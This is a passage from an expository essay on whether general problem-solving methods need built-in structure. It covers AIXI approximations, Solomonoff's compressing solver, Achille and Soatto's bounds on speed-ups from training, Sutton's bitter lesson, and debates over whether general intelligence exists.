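In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on Monte Carlo AIXI, Veness, Ng and colleagues concluded that "the essential characteristic of AIXI, its generality, can be largely preserved". The evidence is that one learning method, with no knowledge of the rules, learned to play poker, navigate mazes and avoid ghosts. The method is a counterexample to the broadest form of premise 3, because it exploited regularities nobody had built in and took at most a few seconds per move on most of the problems.

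The agent may work only as well as its built-in structure fits the problem. This less favorable interpretation explains more of the results. The proofs apply only to environments that suffix trees can describe, the test problems were small enough for such trees, and people chose the encodings and settings for each one. The networks trained on random programs had a wider range of hypotheses but failed on sequences longer than those in training. None of these systems has shown AIXI's generality outside the conditions its developers set up.

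However, the built-in structure was much broader than knowledge of any one problem. The assumption that the recent past predicts the next percept holds for card games, mazes and many other things. These programs are general because they learn within a class of problems, but that class is far smaller than AIXI's.

Veness and colleagues point out two ways to widen the class of hypotheses. Two mixtures can be combined into one that covers both sets of hypotheses, and the trees could branch on features of the past other than the last few bits. Someone still has to choose the extra hypotheses or features. Veness and colleagues also considered three much larger classes of model that other researchers had already worked out, but with these the time per prediction would grow exponentially with the length of the history.

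## Learning structure from past problems

Universal search starts from scratch on every problem, and each extra bit in a solver's description doubles the time the search may need. In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, Solomonoff (2013, a reissue of a 1985 paper) proposed shortening the search by reusing parts of earlier solutions. When a sequence of operations recurs in successful programs, the system gives it a short name, which makes later programs that contain the sequence shorter.

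For example, suppose a solver's program is a list of ten operations and naming each one takes 10 bits, for a total of 100 bits. After many problems, the system has given 10-bit names to three sequences that together make up the whole program. The description is now 30 bits long, so universal search is faster by a factor of

2¹⁰⁰ / 2³⁰ = 2⁷⁰ ≈ 10²¹

If the program takes one second to run, the limit on the search falls from 4 × 10²² years to 34 years. A thousand computers sharing the work would finish in about 12 days. Nobody built the three sequences into the system, so premise 3 now depends on how much a solver can learn from past problems and how much computation the learning takes.

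### A solver that compresses its own solutions

Solomonoff's system keeps a probability distribution over candidate solutions. It tries them roughly in order of time required divided by probability, starting with the lowest, much as a gambler who wants one big prize should start with the bets that offer the best chance per dollar. If the right answer has probability *p* and takes *t* seconds to generate and test, the search takes less than 2*t*/*p* seconds. Solomonoff proved that no search can be more than twice as fast, provided the distribution contains everything anyone knows about the problem. He warned that this did not mean he had solved most of AI, because the hard part is getting that knowledge into the distribution.

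After solving a problem, the system spends about the same amount of time on compression. It looks for a joint description of its old knowledge and the new solution that is shorter than the two separate descriptions combined. Solomonoff compared this to the way Kepler's laws summarise Tycho Brahe's measurements of the planets.

One of his examples is learning arithmetic notation. The system is given questions such as "35, 41, +" with the answer 76. It can write programs with seven symbols, three for the items in the question and four for the arithmetic operations. The right program here uses three symbols to take the first number, take the second and add them. If all symbols are equally likely, this program has a probability of 1/343. After many examples, the system finds that programs nearly always begin with the first number and then the second, which raises the probability to about 1/7.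 It then finds that the sign in the question predicts the operation, and the probability approaches 1. The system learns what the plus sign means from the examples, although people supplied the seven symbols.

In 1985 this was mostly a plan. Solomonoff wrote that "very little has been programmed", and the one program written specifically for the system compressed text by naming common sequences. He expected a human operator to do the compression until the system had learned enough to do it alone. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he later described a "Baby Machine" that starts with little knowledge of any particular problem and works up from very simple problems to harder ones. He thought that updating the distribution after each success was harder than writing the series of problems.

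The order of the problems matters because the system learns only from problems it can already solve. If even the easiest one would take a century, the system has nothing to learn from. Schmidhuber's solver for the Towers of Hanoi also needed an easier task first, and practice on that task made its search about a thousand times faster. A teacher who chooses a good series of problems therefore supplies some of the structure, even without writing any solutions.

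### How much training can save

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) works out the largest speed-up that past data can provide. It assumes that a checker, such as a set of tests for a program or a proof checker for a proof, can recognise a right answer.

Let *h* be a series of steps that solves a new task, T(*h*) the number of steps, and ℓ(*h*) the length in bits of its description. An untrained solver needs time T(*h*) · 2^ℓ(*h*) to find it. Let ℓ(*h* | *D*) be the length of the description for a solver that has learned from the data *D*. That solver needs time T(*h*) · 2^ℓ(*h* | *D*). Dividing one time by the other and taking logarithms gives

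log₂(speed-up) = ℓ(*h*) − ℓ(*h* | *D*)

With the best possible compression, the right side becomes K(*h*) − K(*h* | *D*), the information the data share with the solution. Each shared bit halves the search, so in the example with three named sequences the data supplied 70 bits. A hint works the same way. Achille and Soatto calculate that ten useful bits in a prompt can make a search about 1,000 times faster.

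The algebra is this simple because Achille and Soatto measure time by dividing the number of steps a solver takes by its probability of success. Suppose a solver has to find a 40-bit password. It could guess the first 20 bits at random and try all the possibilities for the rest, which takes about a million steps, but the guess is right only about once in a million attempts. Dividing the steps by the probability gives 2⁴⁰, the same as for trying every password, so a solver can't look fast just by being lucky. The definition also lets them apply the theory to language models, which generate reasoning one step at a time and assign each possible step a probability.

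The theorem puts an upper bound on how much time experience can save, but it doesn't show how to achieve that saving. The speed-up leaves out the time spent on training, and no program can compute K, so a real system may miss most of the information in its data.

Achille and Soatto also prove that a solver has to learn only if its time is limited. A chess player with unlimited time needs no training, because it can find the best move by searching every line of play. Suppose a task takes 2⁴⁰ steps without learning. A solver limited to 2¹⁰ steps needs 30 bits of information from past data, one limited to 2³⁰ steps needs 10 bits, and one limited to 2⁴⁰ steps needs none. More computing time can therefore reduce how much a system has to learn, and measuring only its accuracy won't detect this. Achille and Soatto recommend rewarding systems for speed as well as for right answers, and note that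 many reasoning models are already trained this way.

These results don't carry over to problems without a checker. A doctor can't give a patient every drug and keep whichever works. However much time she has to think, she needs evidence from earlier patients to know what a good treatment looks like. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that their restriction is narrow and that most real problems require both learning what is right and searching for it.

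### Whether complex sources help most

If the same process *q* generates the training data and the new task independently, the data can help only by revealing something about *q*. Achille and Soatto conclude that

log₂(speed-up) ≤ K(*q*)

If a 20-bit program describes the process that generates the data, training can make the search at most about a million times faster, however many examples the solver sees. The universal prior has a very short description, so solutions drawn independently from it share almost nothing that a solver could learn. Achille and Soatto therefore argue that learning helps most when the source of the data is complex, which they present as a challenge to the idea that simplicity aids learning.

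A preference for simplicity is compatible with learning from a complex source. The complexity of the source limits how much there is to learn, while a preference for simplicity helps a learner choose among explanations of what it has seen. For example, a library of mathematics with thousands of theorems takes a great many bits to describe, but a new proof may need only a few lines if it can cite them. The solver is fast because each new proof has a short description given the library.

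Memorising details is less risky when a solver can check its results. If it tries a useless trick from an old problem, it loses only the time the check takes. A learner that has to predict without a checker may mistake a coincidence in its data for a rule.

Young's work on universal prediction from datasets proves that the predictor's total excess error is at most this same number, the complexity of the source. Training on a complex source can therefore save a solver more time, but a predictor may make more errors while learning about it. Training on a simple source saves little time because an untrained universal solver is already almost as fast as a trained one.

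K(*q*) is only an upper limit, so complexity alone doesn't guarantee a benefit. Suppose each task depends on one of a million unrelated facts, all equally likely. After 1,000 tasks, the chance that the next one needs a fact the solver has already seen is at most 0.1%. Experience helps much more if some facts come up often and others rarely.

Achille and Soatto assume that real data follow a pattern of this kind, called Hilberg's law. It holds that the information a text of length *n* shares with the next *n* symbols grows as *n*^β, where β is about 0.8 for natural language. From a more general version of the law, they derive that training on *n* tokens (short pieces of text) reduces the search for a solution of *T* tokens by a number of bits proportional to

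*T*^β − β*T* / *n*^(1−β)

For a solution of 10,000 tokens, training on 100,000 tokens would give about half of the maximum saving in bits, and training on ten billion would give about 95%. Achille and Soatto say that models trained from scratch need far more data than their formula suggests, partly because a fact may have to appear several times in training before a model can learn that it is useful. The formula also assumes that new tasks come from the same source as old ones. Ebtekar and colleagues showed, with their no free lunch theorem for learning across problems, that past success can't guarantee this.

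### The bitter lesson

The history of AI offers evidence about how learned structure compares with built-in structure. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use more computation have ended up far ahead of methods based on human knowledge.

His first example is chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. This dismayed researchers who had spent years on methods that used human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs beat top Go players by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. General methods also overtook those built on human knowledge in image recognition.

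Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to assume their computing power is fixed, so they add human knowledge, which always helps at first. He argues that progress eventually levels off and the added knowledge hinders further progress. He concludes that researchers should build in "only the meta-methods" that can find the world's complexity.

If the cost of computing halves roughly every two years, a trick that makes a program ten times faster saves about seven years of waiting. Getting a factor of 2⁷⁰ the same way would take about 140 years. Cheaper computing can replace a modest amount of built-in knowledge, but it can't make a blind search through long programs practical. The methods in most of Sutton's examples won because they found structure in data or in play.

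| System | What people built in | What the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program of 1997 | Rules, deep search, special hardware | Little |
| Go programs | Rules, search, a learning method | How good a position is, from self-play |
| Statistical speech recognition | The form of the model | Patterns in recorded speech |
| Neural networks for images | A few assumptions, such as that a pattern looks the same anywhere in a picture | Visual features |
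| Language models | The network's design and training method | Patterns in text, most of it written by people |

These cases count against premise 3. Except in chess, the systems learned most of the structure they used, and people found the resources required acceptable. The designers still chose the goals, the form of the models and the data, although they have kept building in less structure. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that since Sutton's essay, image networks built on the assumption in the table have largely given way to designs that assume even less. But Sutton generalises from a handful of fields, all of which suited search or learning. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that the approach keeps winning and asks how far the set of suitable problems extends.

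Language models are the disputed case because, although nobody wrote the rules of grammar into them, they learn from text full of existing human knowledge. Sutton regards this dependence as a weakness. According to The Tech (2026), he has called large-scale training of this kind a "dead end" for superintelligence, and he argues for agents that keep learning from experience while in use.

In a 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel argued for starting with human text. Imitating people gives a model a reasonable prior, so it gets some answers right and can then learn from its successes. Sutton disagreed, saying that a prior has to be the basis for actual knowledge. For tasks with a checker, though, Achille and Soatto's theorem supports Patel. A model that solves one problem in a trillion will almost never see a success to learn from, while one that solves one in a hundred soon will. Any data that make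 right answers more likely will speed up the search, whether or not they count as knowledge. Imitation and reinforcement learning also overlap. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* points out that the newer "reasoning" language models are trained with reinforcement learning.

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, John Carmack's company, to start his own laboratory, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. He and his co-founder Khurram Javed defend the big world hypothesis, the view that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations (Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). If they are right, experience could keep making a solver faster without limit, because the complexity of the source would never run out. Sutton has designed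 an architecture in which an agent sets its own subproblems and learns skills for solving them. But according to Hu (2026), a Chinese report on a talk he gave in July, Sutton said that he couldn't yet build it and that artificial general intelligence might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) objects that the comparison with games fails for language. A Go program can produce as many new games as it needs, because the rules determine who wins. A language model can produce more examples of what a summary looks like, but it can't make up the facts that belong in one. Rogers concludes that a system has to depend on human knowledge when human knowledge is a large part of what it models. This is convincing for facts that only people have recorded, but an agent that can run its own experiments could discover other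 facts itself.

Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* accepts Sutton's general direction but argues that scaling alone doesn't remove unpredictable errors, which users tend to run into where they most need help.

### Whether neural networks prefer simple functions

A network that learns without much built-in knowledge still needs an inductive bias. In 2024 Goldblum and colleagues argued that neural networks generalise across many fields because both they and real data favour functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. Ebtekar and colleagues object in general to arguments from past success, but they don't otherwise dispute this explanation. They also survey research on how such a bias might arise.

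Neural networks can approximate any function, but that doesn't explain why they make good predictions on new inputs. Histograms can approximate any function too, so Ebtekar and colleagues call this common explanation for neural networks' success misleading.

Counting gives a better explanation. Suppose a network has 30 weights, each either 0 or 1. If a simple function needs particular values for only 10 of them, the other 20 can take any values, so about a million settings compute that function. A complicated function that needs 25 particular values has only 32 settings. Picking the weights by coin toss would therefore produce the simple function about 33,000 times as often. Each extra weight that a function needs halves the chance of getting it, much as each extra bit of length halves a program's weight in the universal prior.

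Real networks are less tidy, but Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) proved a related result for wide networks. A disproportionately large share of the possible settings of a wide network computes functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Other researchers have found that networks chosen at random from those that fit the training data often generalise well, which is consistent with this proof. Jacot (2026) suggests a different mechanism. Under certain assumptions, a measure of the size of a network's weights closely tracks the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function.

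The networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on random programs provide indirect evidence too. They predict new sequences well, and by the no free lunch theorem for learning, the training data can't fully explain this. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore infer that some of the bias must come from the network or the training method.

These results don't establish that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction. A narrow network is not the same as a short program, and nobody has shown that the bias extends to short programs in general. It is also unclear whether ordinary training keeps Jacot's measure small. The counting argument also leaves out computing time. In the example with 30 weights, someone choosing settings at random would need about 1,000 tries to find the simple function, and that number would double with each additional weight the function needed. The same exponential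 growth makes universal search too slow. Developers instead adjust the weights gradually to reduce the errors, and according to Ebtekar and colleagues, it is not yet known what the counting results imply for practical training methods.

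## Whether general intelligence is feasible

Neural networks can learn many kinds of structure, but researchers disagree about whether such learning could amount to general intelligence. Some doubt that general intelligence exists, even in people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do roughly the same range of mental work as people.

### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the coin

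François Chollet, the creator of the neural network software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that there is no such thing as general intelligence. His main evidence was the no free lunch theorem, under which no method beats chance across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence makes sense only relative to a specific problem, and that humans are specialised in being human just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses.

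Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepted the theorem but argued that it doesn't matter here, because it gives equal weight to universes in which the past reveals nothing about the future. He compared several ways of predicting coin tosses to explain what "more general" can mean in a universe with regularities.

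The least general predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73 and never learns anything. It is the best possible predictor for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time.

The next one is Laplace's rule of succession. It starts from the assumption that every frequency of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives

P(heads next) = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

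Before any tosses, the estimated probability of heads is 1/2. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, which leaves 1/6 for tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails it is 151/227, or about 0.67. Monte Carlo AIXI uses almost the same formula in the leaves of its trees, but adds ½ to each count instead of 1.

If the coin does land heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule soon predicts almost as well as the specialist. After nine heads in twelve tosses it puts the probability of heads at 0.71, and after 146 heads in 200 tosses it puts it at 0.73. The table compares the predictors by log loss, so lower numbers are better.

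| 200 tosses | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 heads in no particular order | 168 bits | 172 bits | 200 bits |
| 14 heads in no particular order | 358 bits | 78 bits | 200 bits |
| 100 heads in no particular order | 234 bits | 204 bits | 200 bits |
| Heads, tails, tails, over and over | 282 bits | 188 bits | 200 bits |

Laplace's rule does only about 4 bits worse than the specialist on the coin the specialist is designed for, and 280 bits better on a coin that rarely lands heads. When the coin is fair, it also does only about 4 bits worse than the fixed guess of 0.5.

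Laplace's rule misses the pattern in the last row and settles on a probability of about 1/3 for heads. A person would notice the repetition. If she guesses at 50% for twelve tosses and then assigns 99% to the correct result each time, she loses only about 15 bits. Solomonoff induction is more general, because it can learn any pattern that a program much shorter than the data can produce.

This is a good answer to Chollet's use of the theorem. One predictor can be more general than another without beating chance in every possible universe, if it does well in a wider range of regular universes and loses little in the rest. But which predictor is more general depends on which universes we count, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. Noticing patterns wouldn't help a predictor in a universe where they broke as often as they continued.

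The comparison also leaves out computing time. Laplace's rule needs only two counters, while no computer can run Solomonoff induction, so the example does not settle whether a general method can run in an acceptable amount of time. The person is the most useful case for that question, because she has limited computing power and still learns patterns that nobody built into her.

Chollet also argued from built-in knowledge, asking whether a newborn human brain, which expects hands and a moving head, would survive in the body of an octopus. Yudkowsky replied that experience can change some built-in expectations but not others. The predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 cannot learn from the tosses. A Laplace predictor that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails also begins at 0.73, but if the coin lands heads 7% of the time, its estimate falls to about 0.13 after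 a thousand tosses and 0.08 after ten thousand.

He didn't know which kind of predictor the brain's movement control resembles. But he pointed out that people have learned to drive cars, fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon, although evolution didn't prepare them for any of this. Built-in structure therefore doesn't rule out generality, as long as data can override it.

### Armstrong's three abilities

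Someone can accept all this and still expect generalists to lose to specialists in practice. Armstrong worried about this for computable versions of AIXI and, in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, sketched a model of how it could happen.

In the model, each system has social, spatial and scientific abilities, scored from 0 to 100. A system's power is the product of the three scores, so a serious weakness in one ability limits the whole system. Armstrong supposed that the following systems take equal effort to build.

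| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The best choice here is the system with one overwhelming strength and a bare minimum of everything else, but this follows from the assumed amounts of effort. If effort depended only on the total number of points, the third system would need 110 points and the first only 30, and an even spread would always be best. Armstrong offered the numbers as a possibility and did not base them on measurements.

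Armstrong's model also depends on how well specialists work together. If we could combine a social specialist (100, 5, 5) with a spatial one (5, 100, 5) without loss, we would get (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000, twenty times that of either alone. Armstrong supposed that the two interfere and produce only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than either has alone.

One commenter replied that people already know how to combine specialists, and cited the weighted majority algorithm. Every expert starts with the same weight, the algorithm follows the weighted vote, and experts who were wrong lose part of their weight. If each wrong prediction halves an expert's weight, and the best of 1,000 experts makes ten mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 48 mistakes. The commenter added that in principle every prediction problem can be reduced to predicting bits.

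Someone else objected that the hard part is combining experts on different subjects. A person planning a voyage like Columbus's has to divide her time among charming royal sponsors, inspecting ships and testing the crew. Experts on the individual tasks can't tell her how to divide it. The objection is right about voting, which works only when all the experts answer the same question. It leaves open whether a system could learn to make such trade-offs, as people do.

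The commenter who suggested a module for acquiring skills thought that people can learn a new subject only if it fits a way of thinking their brains already have. Wei Dai asked why, if specialists are so much better, evolution hadn't produced species specialised in the jobs people do. Instead, a single species learned chemical engineering, programming and hundreds of other trades.

In the discussion that followed, defenders of Armstrong's doubt answered that humans score poorly on formal measures of the kind used for AIXI, since they can't predict what a complicated random program will do. Others replied that nothing with limited computing power can do this. Because every possible system shares this failure, it is weak evidence that humans lack generality.

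Armstrong's doubt about AIXI itself has held up fairly well. AIXI*tl* is far too slow to use, and Monte Carlo AIXI learned only small games. He also argued that decades of slow progress on general systems should lower our estimate of how feasible they are, but by the same reasoning, the wide range of work single models can now do should raise it.

### General or universal

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, revived the dispute on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people only seem general to themselves and that their generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which people are terrible at compared with computers because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

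Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, such as AIXI's, is competence in all computable environments. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, but argued that the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers both brains and today's large AI models approximate Turing machines, meaning they come close to being universal computers.

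That argument shows at most that a system able to compute anything could eventually be general. An ordinary laptop is also close to a universal computer, but it can do nothing useful until somebody finds the right program. Universal search would eventually find that program, but it could take longer than the age of the universe.

Hassabis had a better argument, which was that people invented chess, science and jumbo jets using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence that people are general because they can learn. It is consistent with LeCun's example, which shows that people are not efficiently general, since a program designed for chess plays far better than they do.

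Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues responded in February 2026 that humans are not general even in Hassabis's sense. With finite memory, time and attention, they wrote, people can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". This is true as a count. But almost all possible functions are noise, and no system could do well on them. The count doesn't measure what share of the problems with usable structure people can learn to solve.

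### The 2026 case for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality. They point out that if there are infinitely many tasks, a system with finite energy can devote almost none of it to each one. They present this as a restatement of the no free lunch theorem, but the theorem holds however much energy a system has, so the energy argument is a separate one. It also works only if the tasks have little in common.

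Suppose ten engineering courses each require 40 hours of the same mathematics and 10 hours of their own material. One student can complete all ten in 140 hours. If ten students take one course each, they need 50 hours apiece, or 500 in total. But if each of them has 140 hours, they can spend the extra 90 on their own subjects and will probably do better in them than the student who takes all ten. So a specialist with the same amount of time has the advantage on its own task, but covering many tasks with specialists takes more time in total.

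Learning one task can also make a system worse at another, which is called negative transfer. Suppose two tasks share a single setting *w*. The error on the first is (*w* − 2)² and the error on the second is (*w* + 2)². The best compromise is *w* = 0, which leaves an error of 4 on each task, while two separate settings would leave no error. A network with room for both settings can avoid the conflict if its input indicates which task to perform.

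Some large models do something similar by sending each input to a subset of their parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an admission that specialisation works better. They also allow that a system trained to fold both proteins and laundry might match a protein specialist if it developed specialised internal parts. This concession removes much of the disagreement. Such a system resembles a portfolio of SAT solvers.

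Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its designers chose the network and the training to suit proteins, and it was much more accurate than earlier methods. But those methods were also built for proteins, so we can't infer from AlphaFold's success how a specialist compares with a generalist. They predict that a system that folds both proteins and laundry would do worse, but they haven't tested this.

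They agree with Sutton's bitter lesson and expect that designers will need to know less and less about proteins. They recommend concentrating a system's training on one subject. Their argument doesn't support premise 3, because the specialized system they recommend could learn nearly all of its structure from data.

Goldfeder and colleagues also compare AI with living things, since a species that improves in one niche often gets worse in others. In a March 2026 blog post, Natnael Getahun objected that an organism can't redesign itself or its surroundings, while engineers can change an AI system's architecture and computing budget. He wants researchers to reduce negative transfer rather than give up on general systems. Of a single system that handles both proteins and laundry, he wrote, "If it's cheap and really good at both tasks, why not?" The question is reasonable, but he gave no evidence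 that such a system would be cheap.

### Speed of adaptation as a goal

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence in place of AGI. A system would qualify if it could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure such a system by how quickly it learns new skills.

This goal is more ambitious than most definitions of AGI, which only require matching people. It is also close to what Hassabis meant by "general". Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the choice of word still matters, because people who think of humans as general may try to imitate them and overlook valuable tasks that humans are bad at.

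Measuring how fast a system learns avoids having to test it on an endless list of skills. But somebody still has to choose the tasks it learns, and Goldfeder and colleagues say they haven't defined which tasks are useful. Speed also depends on what the system already knows. A student who took a course last year can pass it again after a day's work without being a fast learner. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence accounts for this by measuring how efficiently a system learns relative to its experience and built-in knowledge.

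Machine Learning Times published a sceptical reply. Its writer thought that the words "superhuman" and "intelligence" keep the hype that the new term was supposed to remove, and noted that LeCun's new company had just raised a billion dollars. But the writer praised the word "adaptable" because it directs attention to something people can measure.

### Arguments that general intelligence is undefined or impossible

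Chollet's claim that intelligence makes sense only relative to a problem has since acquired a mathematical form. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines a system's generality as its average performance,

G(*A*) = E[ Π(τ, *A*; *B*) ]

where *A* is the system, *B* is its budget of computing, memory and data, and Π is its score on a task τ. The average depends on how often each task comes up. Without a list of tasks, their probabilities and a budget, Majumdar argues, the statement that a system is generally intelligent is undefined.

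He also argues that a "universal problem solver" is either impossible or an empty idea. If the tasks include everything, some are undecidable, such as working out whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. If we leave those out, he says, the idea's only content is the restriction. Calling the idea empty goes too far. Knowing that a system can learn most of the work people do for pay is very informative, even though that is a restricted set of tasks.

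Majumdar proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as generally intelligent. Suppose a system must succeed on 99% of tasks to qualify, and it succeeds on exactly 99%. If one task in a thousand changes from a kind it can do to a kind it can't, its success rate falls to 98.9% and it no longer qualifies. Its performance has barely changed, though, because when scores run from 0 to 1, moving a thousandth of the probability to other tasks can change the average score by at most a thousandth. The result is a good reason not to treat AGI as a sharp threshold, but it doesn't show that broad competence is fragile.

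Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the strongest claim, that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that human beings and the open-ended environments in which they act are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, with or without computers. Many of these environments are non-ergodic, which roughly means that a long record of their past doesn't reveal how they will behave in future.

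But a solver doesn't need a complete model of its surroundings, since people manage without one. The atmosphere is a complex system that nobody can model exactly, yet forecasters make useful predictions several days ahead. To show that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would need to explain why approximate models are good enough for people but could never be good enough for machines.

They also argue that rising test scores are poor evidence, because the questions may have leaked into the training data and developers may have tuned their systems to the tests. This is a serious problem for many benchmarks, but much less so for new results that anyone can check, such as a proof of an open conjecture, because no answer existed for the system to memorise.

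### How specialists and general systems compare

Conventional hurricane models calculate the weather from laws of physics that people wrote into them, while Google DeepMind's model learned from records of past weather. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September DeepMind's model had predicted 2026 storm tracks in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific more accurately than every other publicly available model.

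It also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% for predictions five days ahead. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) gives Hurricane Isaias as an example. Conventional models at first predicted that it would head for southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, and it came ashore there, near Destin, in early October. One correct forecast could be luck, so the results for the whole season are better evidence.

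The official forecasters are generalists, at least compared with a weather model. DeepMind's specialist model beat them at the one task it was built for, even though they had its predictions to work from. This supports Goldfeder and colleagues. It also counts against premise 3, because a model that learned its structure did better than models whose makers had supplied the physics.

In chess, too, specialists easily beat the best human players. But Goldfeder and colleagues add that it is not particularly difficult to write a program that beats Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever. A programmer who plays chess badly can therefore beat him by building a specialist. If a generalist can make its own tools, we should compare the specialist with the generalist and its tools together.

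DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo started from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, as Yudkowsky recounts, AlphaGo Zero taught itself in three days to play far better than any human, with a simpler design and no human games or hand-made features. Both programs played only Go, so this is evidence about learning a problem's structure, not about general intelligence.

General models have become much stronger since these debates began. In 2017 Chollet could fairly describe AI systems as specialised in very narrow tasks. Genewein and colleagues list some of what the leading models can now do at high cost:

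- They have proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time.
- They have produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much quantum computers can speed up certain calculations.
- They have rewritten a program of 500,000 lines in another programming language in under two weeks.
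- They have found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them.

Nobody designed a separate system for each of these. The results also answer one of LeCun's arguments against language models, which produce text one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* tokens are all right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

A program of 500,000 lines, at ten tokens a line, is five million tokens long. If one token in 100,000 were wrong, the chance of writing the whole program without an error would be about 2 × 10⁻²². This calculation is correct if errors are independent and nobody fixes them. But a model that can run its program and receive the test results can correct its mistakes, so a long task doesn't require a perfect first attempt.

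A computer can check the results of most of the achievements in the list, so they are better evidence about problems of this kind than about general intelligence as a whole. Genewein and colleagues say that current models remain weak at learning continually, planning robustly and working with very long texts. They describe these models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

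Other experts disagree about what to call such systems. In January 2026 Hassabis said they were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. Two weeks later Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think this is the straightforward conclusion if we compare machines with people fairly. They assume that humans are generally intelligent, which LeCun denies.

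Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead the development of Google's Gemini models, takes a position in between. According to The Decoder, he told an interviewer that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still can't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. The proofs in the list make the claim about breakthroughs harder to defend. The claim about learning matters more for this dispute, because a system that can't keep learning is limited to what its training and current instructions provide.

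### Why a broadly trained model is not structure-blind

A model like this can be general because it has learned the structure of a great many problems. Its training data contained the rules of chemistry and the grammar of programming languages, and the network learned much of this without its designers writing it in. The model can apply this knowledge to a new problem and also look for regularities in the problem itself.

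For example, the six solvers that failed on the XOR constraints could not detect that the constraints were equations. A language model trained on text about linear algebra can recognise them from a description, write a short program for Gaussian elimination, and run it. The model needs no preparation specific to XOR constraints. The program it writes is specialised, and takes about as long to run as one that a human expert would write.

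This is close to Armstrong's idea of a system that is good at writing specialised sub-programs. Genewein and colleagues describe a variation in which an AI trains a copy of itself for one job, runs as many copies as the job requires, and shuts them down afterwards. The drawbacks of specialising would then mainly affect the copies, and the original could keep all its other abilities.

Premise 2, that a universal method has no problem-specific structure built in, is therefore a poor description of these models. It fits the untrained network fairly well, apart from its inductive bias. After training, the model contains a lot of structure specific to particular kinds of problem, although people did not put it there by hand. The three-premise argument has a problem either way. If learned structure counts as built in, premise 2 is false of the trained model. Otherwise, the model is a counterexample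 to premise 3 wherever training it took an acceptable amount of computation.

Such a model is not universal. It does well on problems that resemble its training data or that it can break down into familiar parts, but there is no guarantee that it will solve the rest. Ebtekar and colleagues add that as people apply machine learning to more general problems, the assumptions they need become more complicated and harder to defend in advance. A user can check a proof or a program the model produces, but when she can't check an answer, she has to rely on the new problem being similar enough to those the model has learned from.
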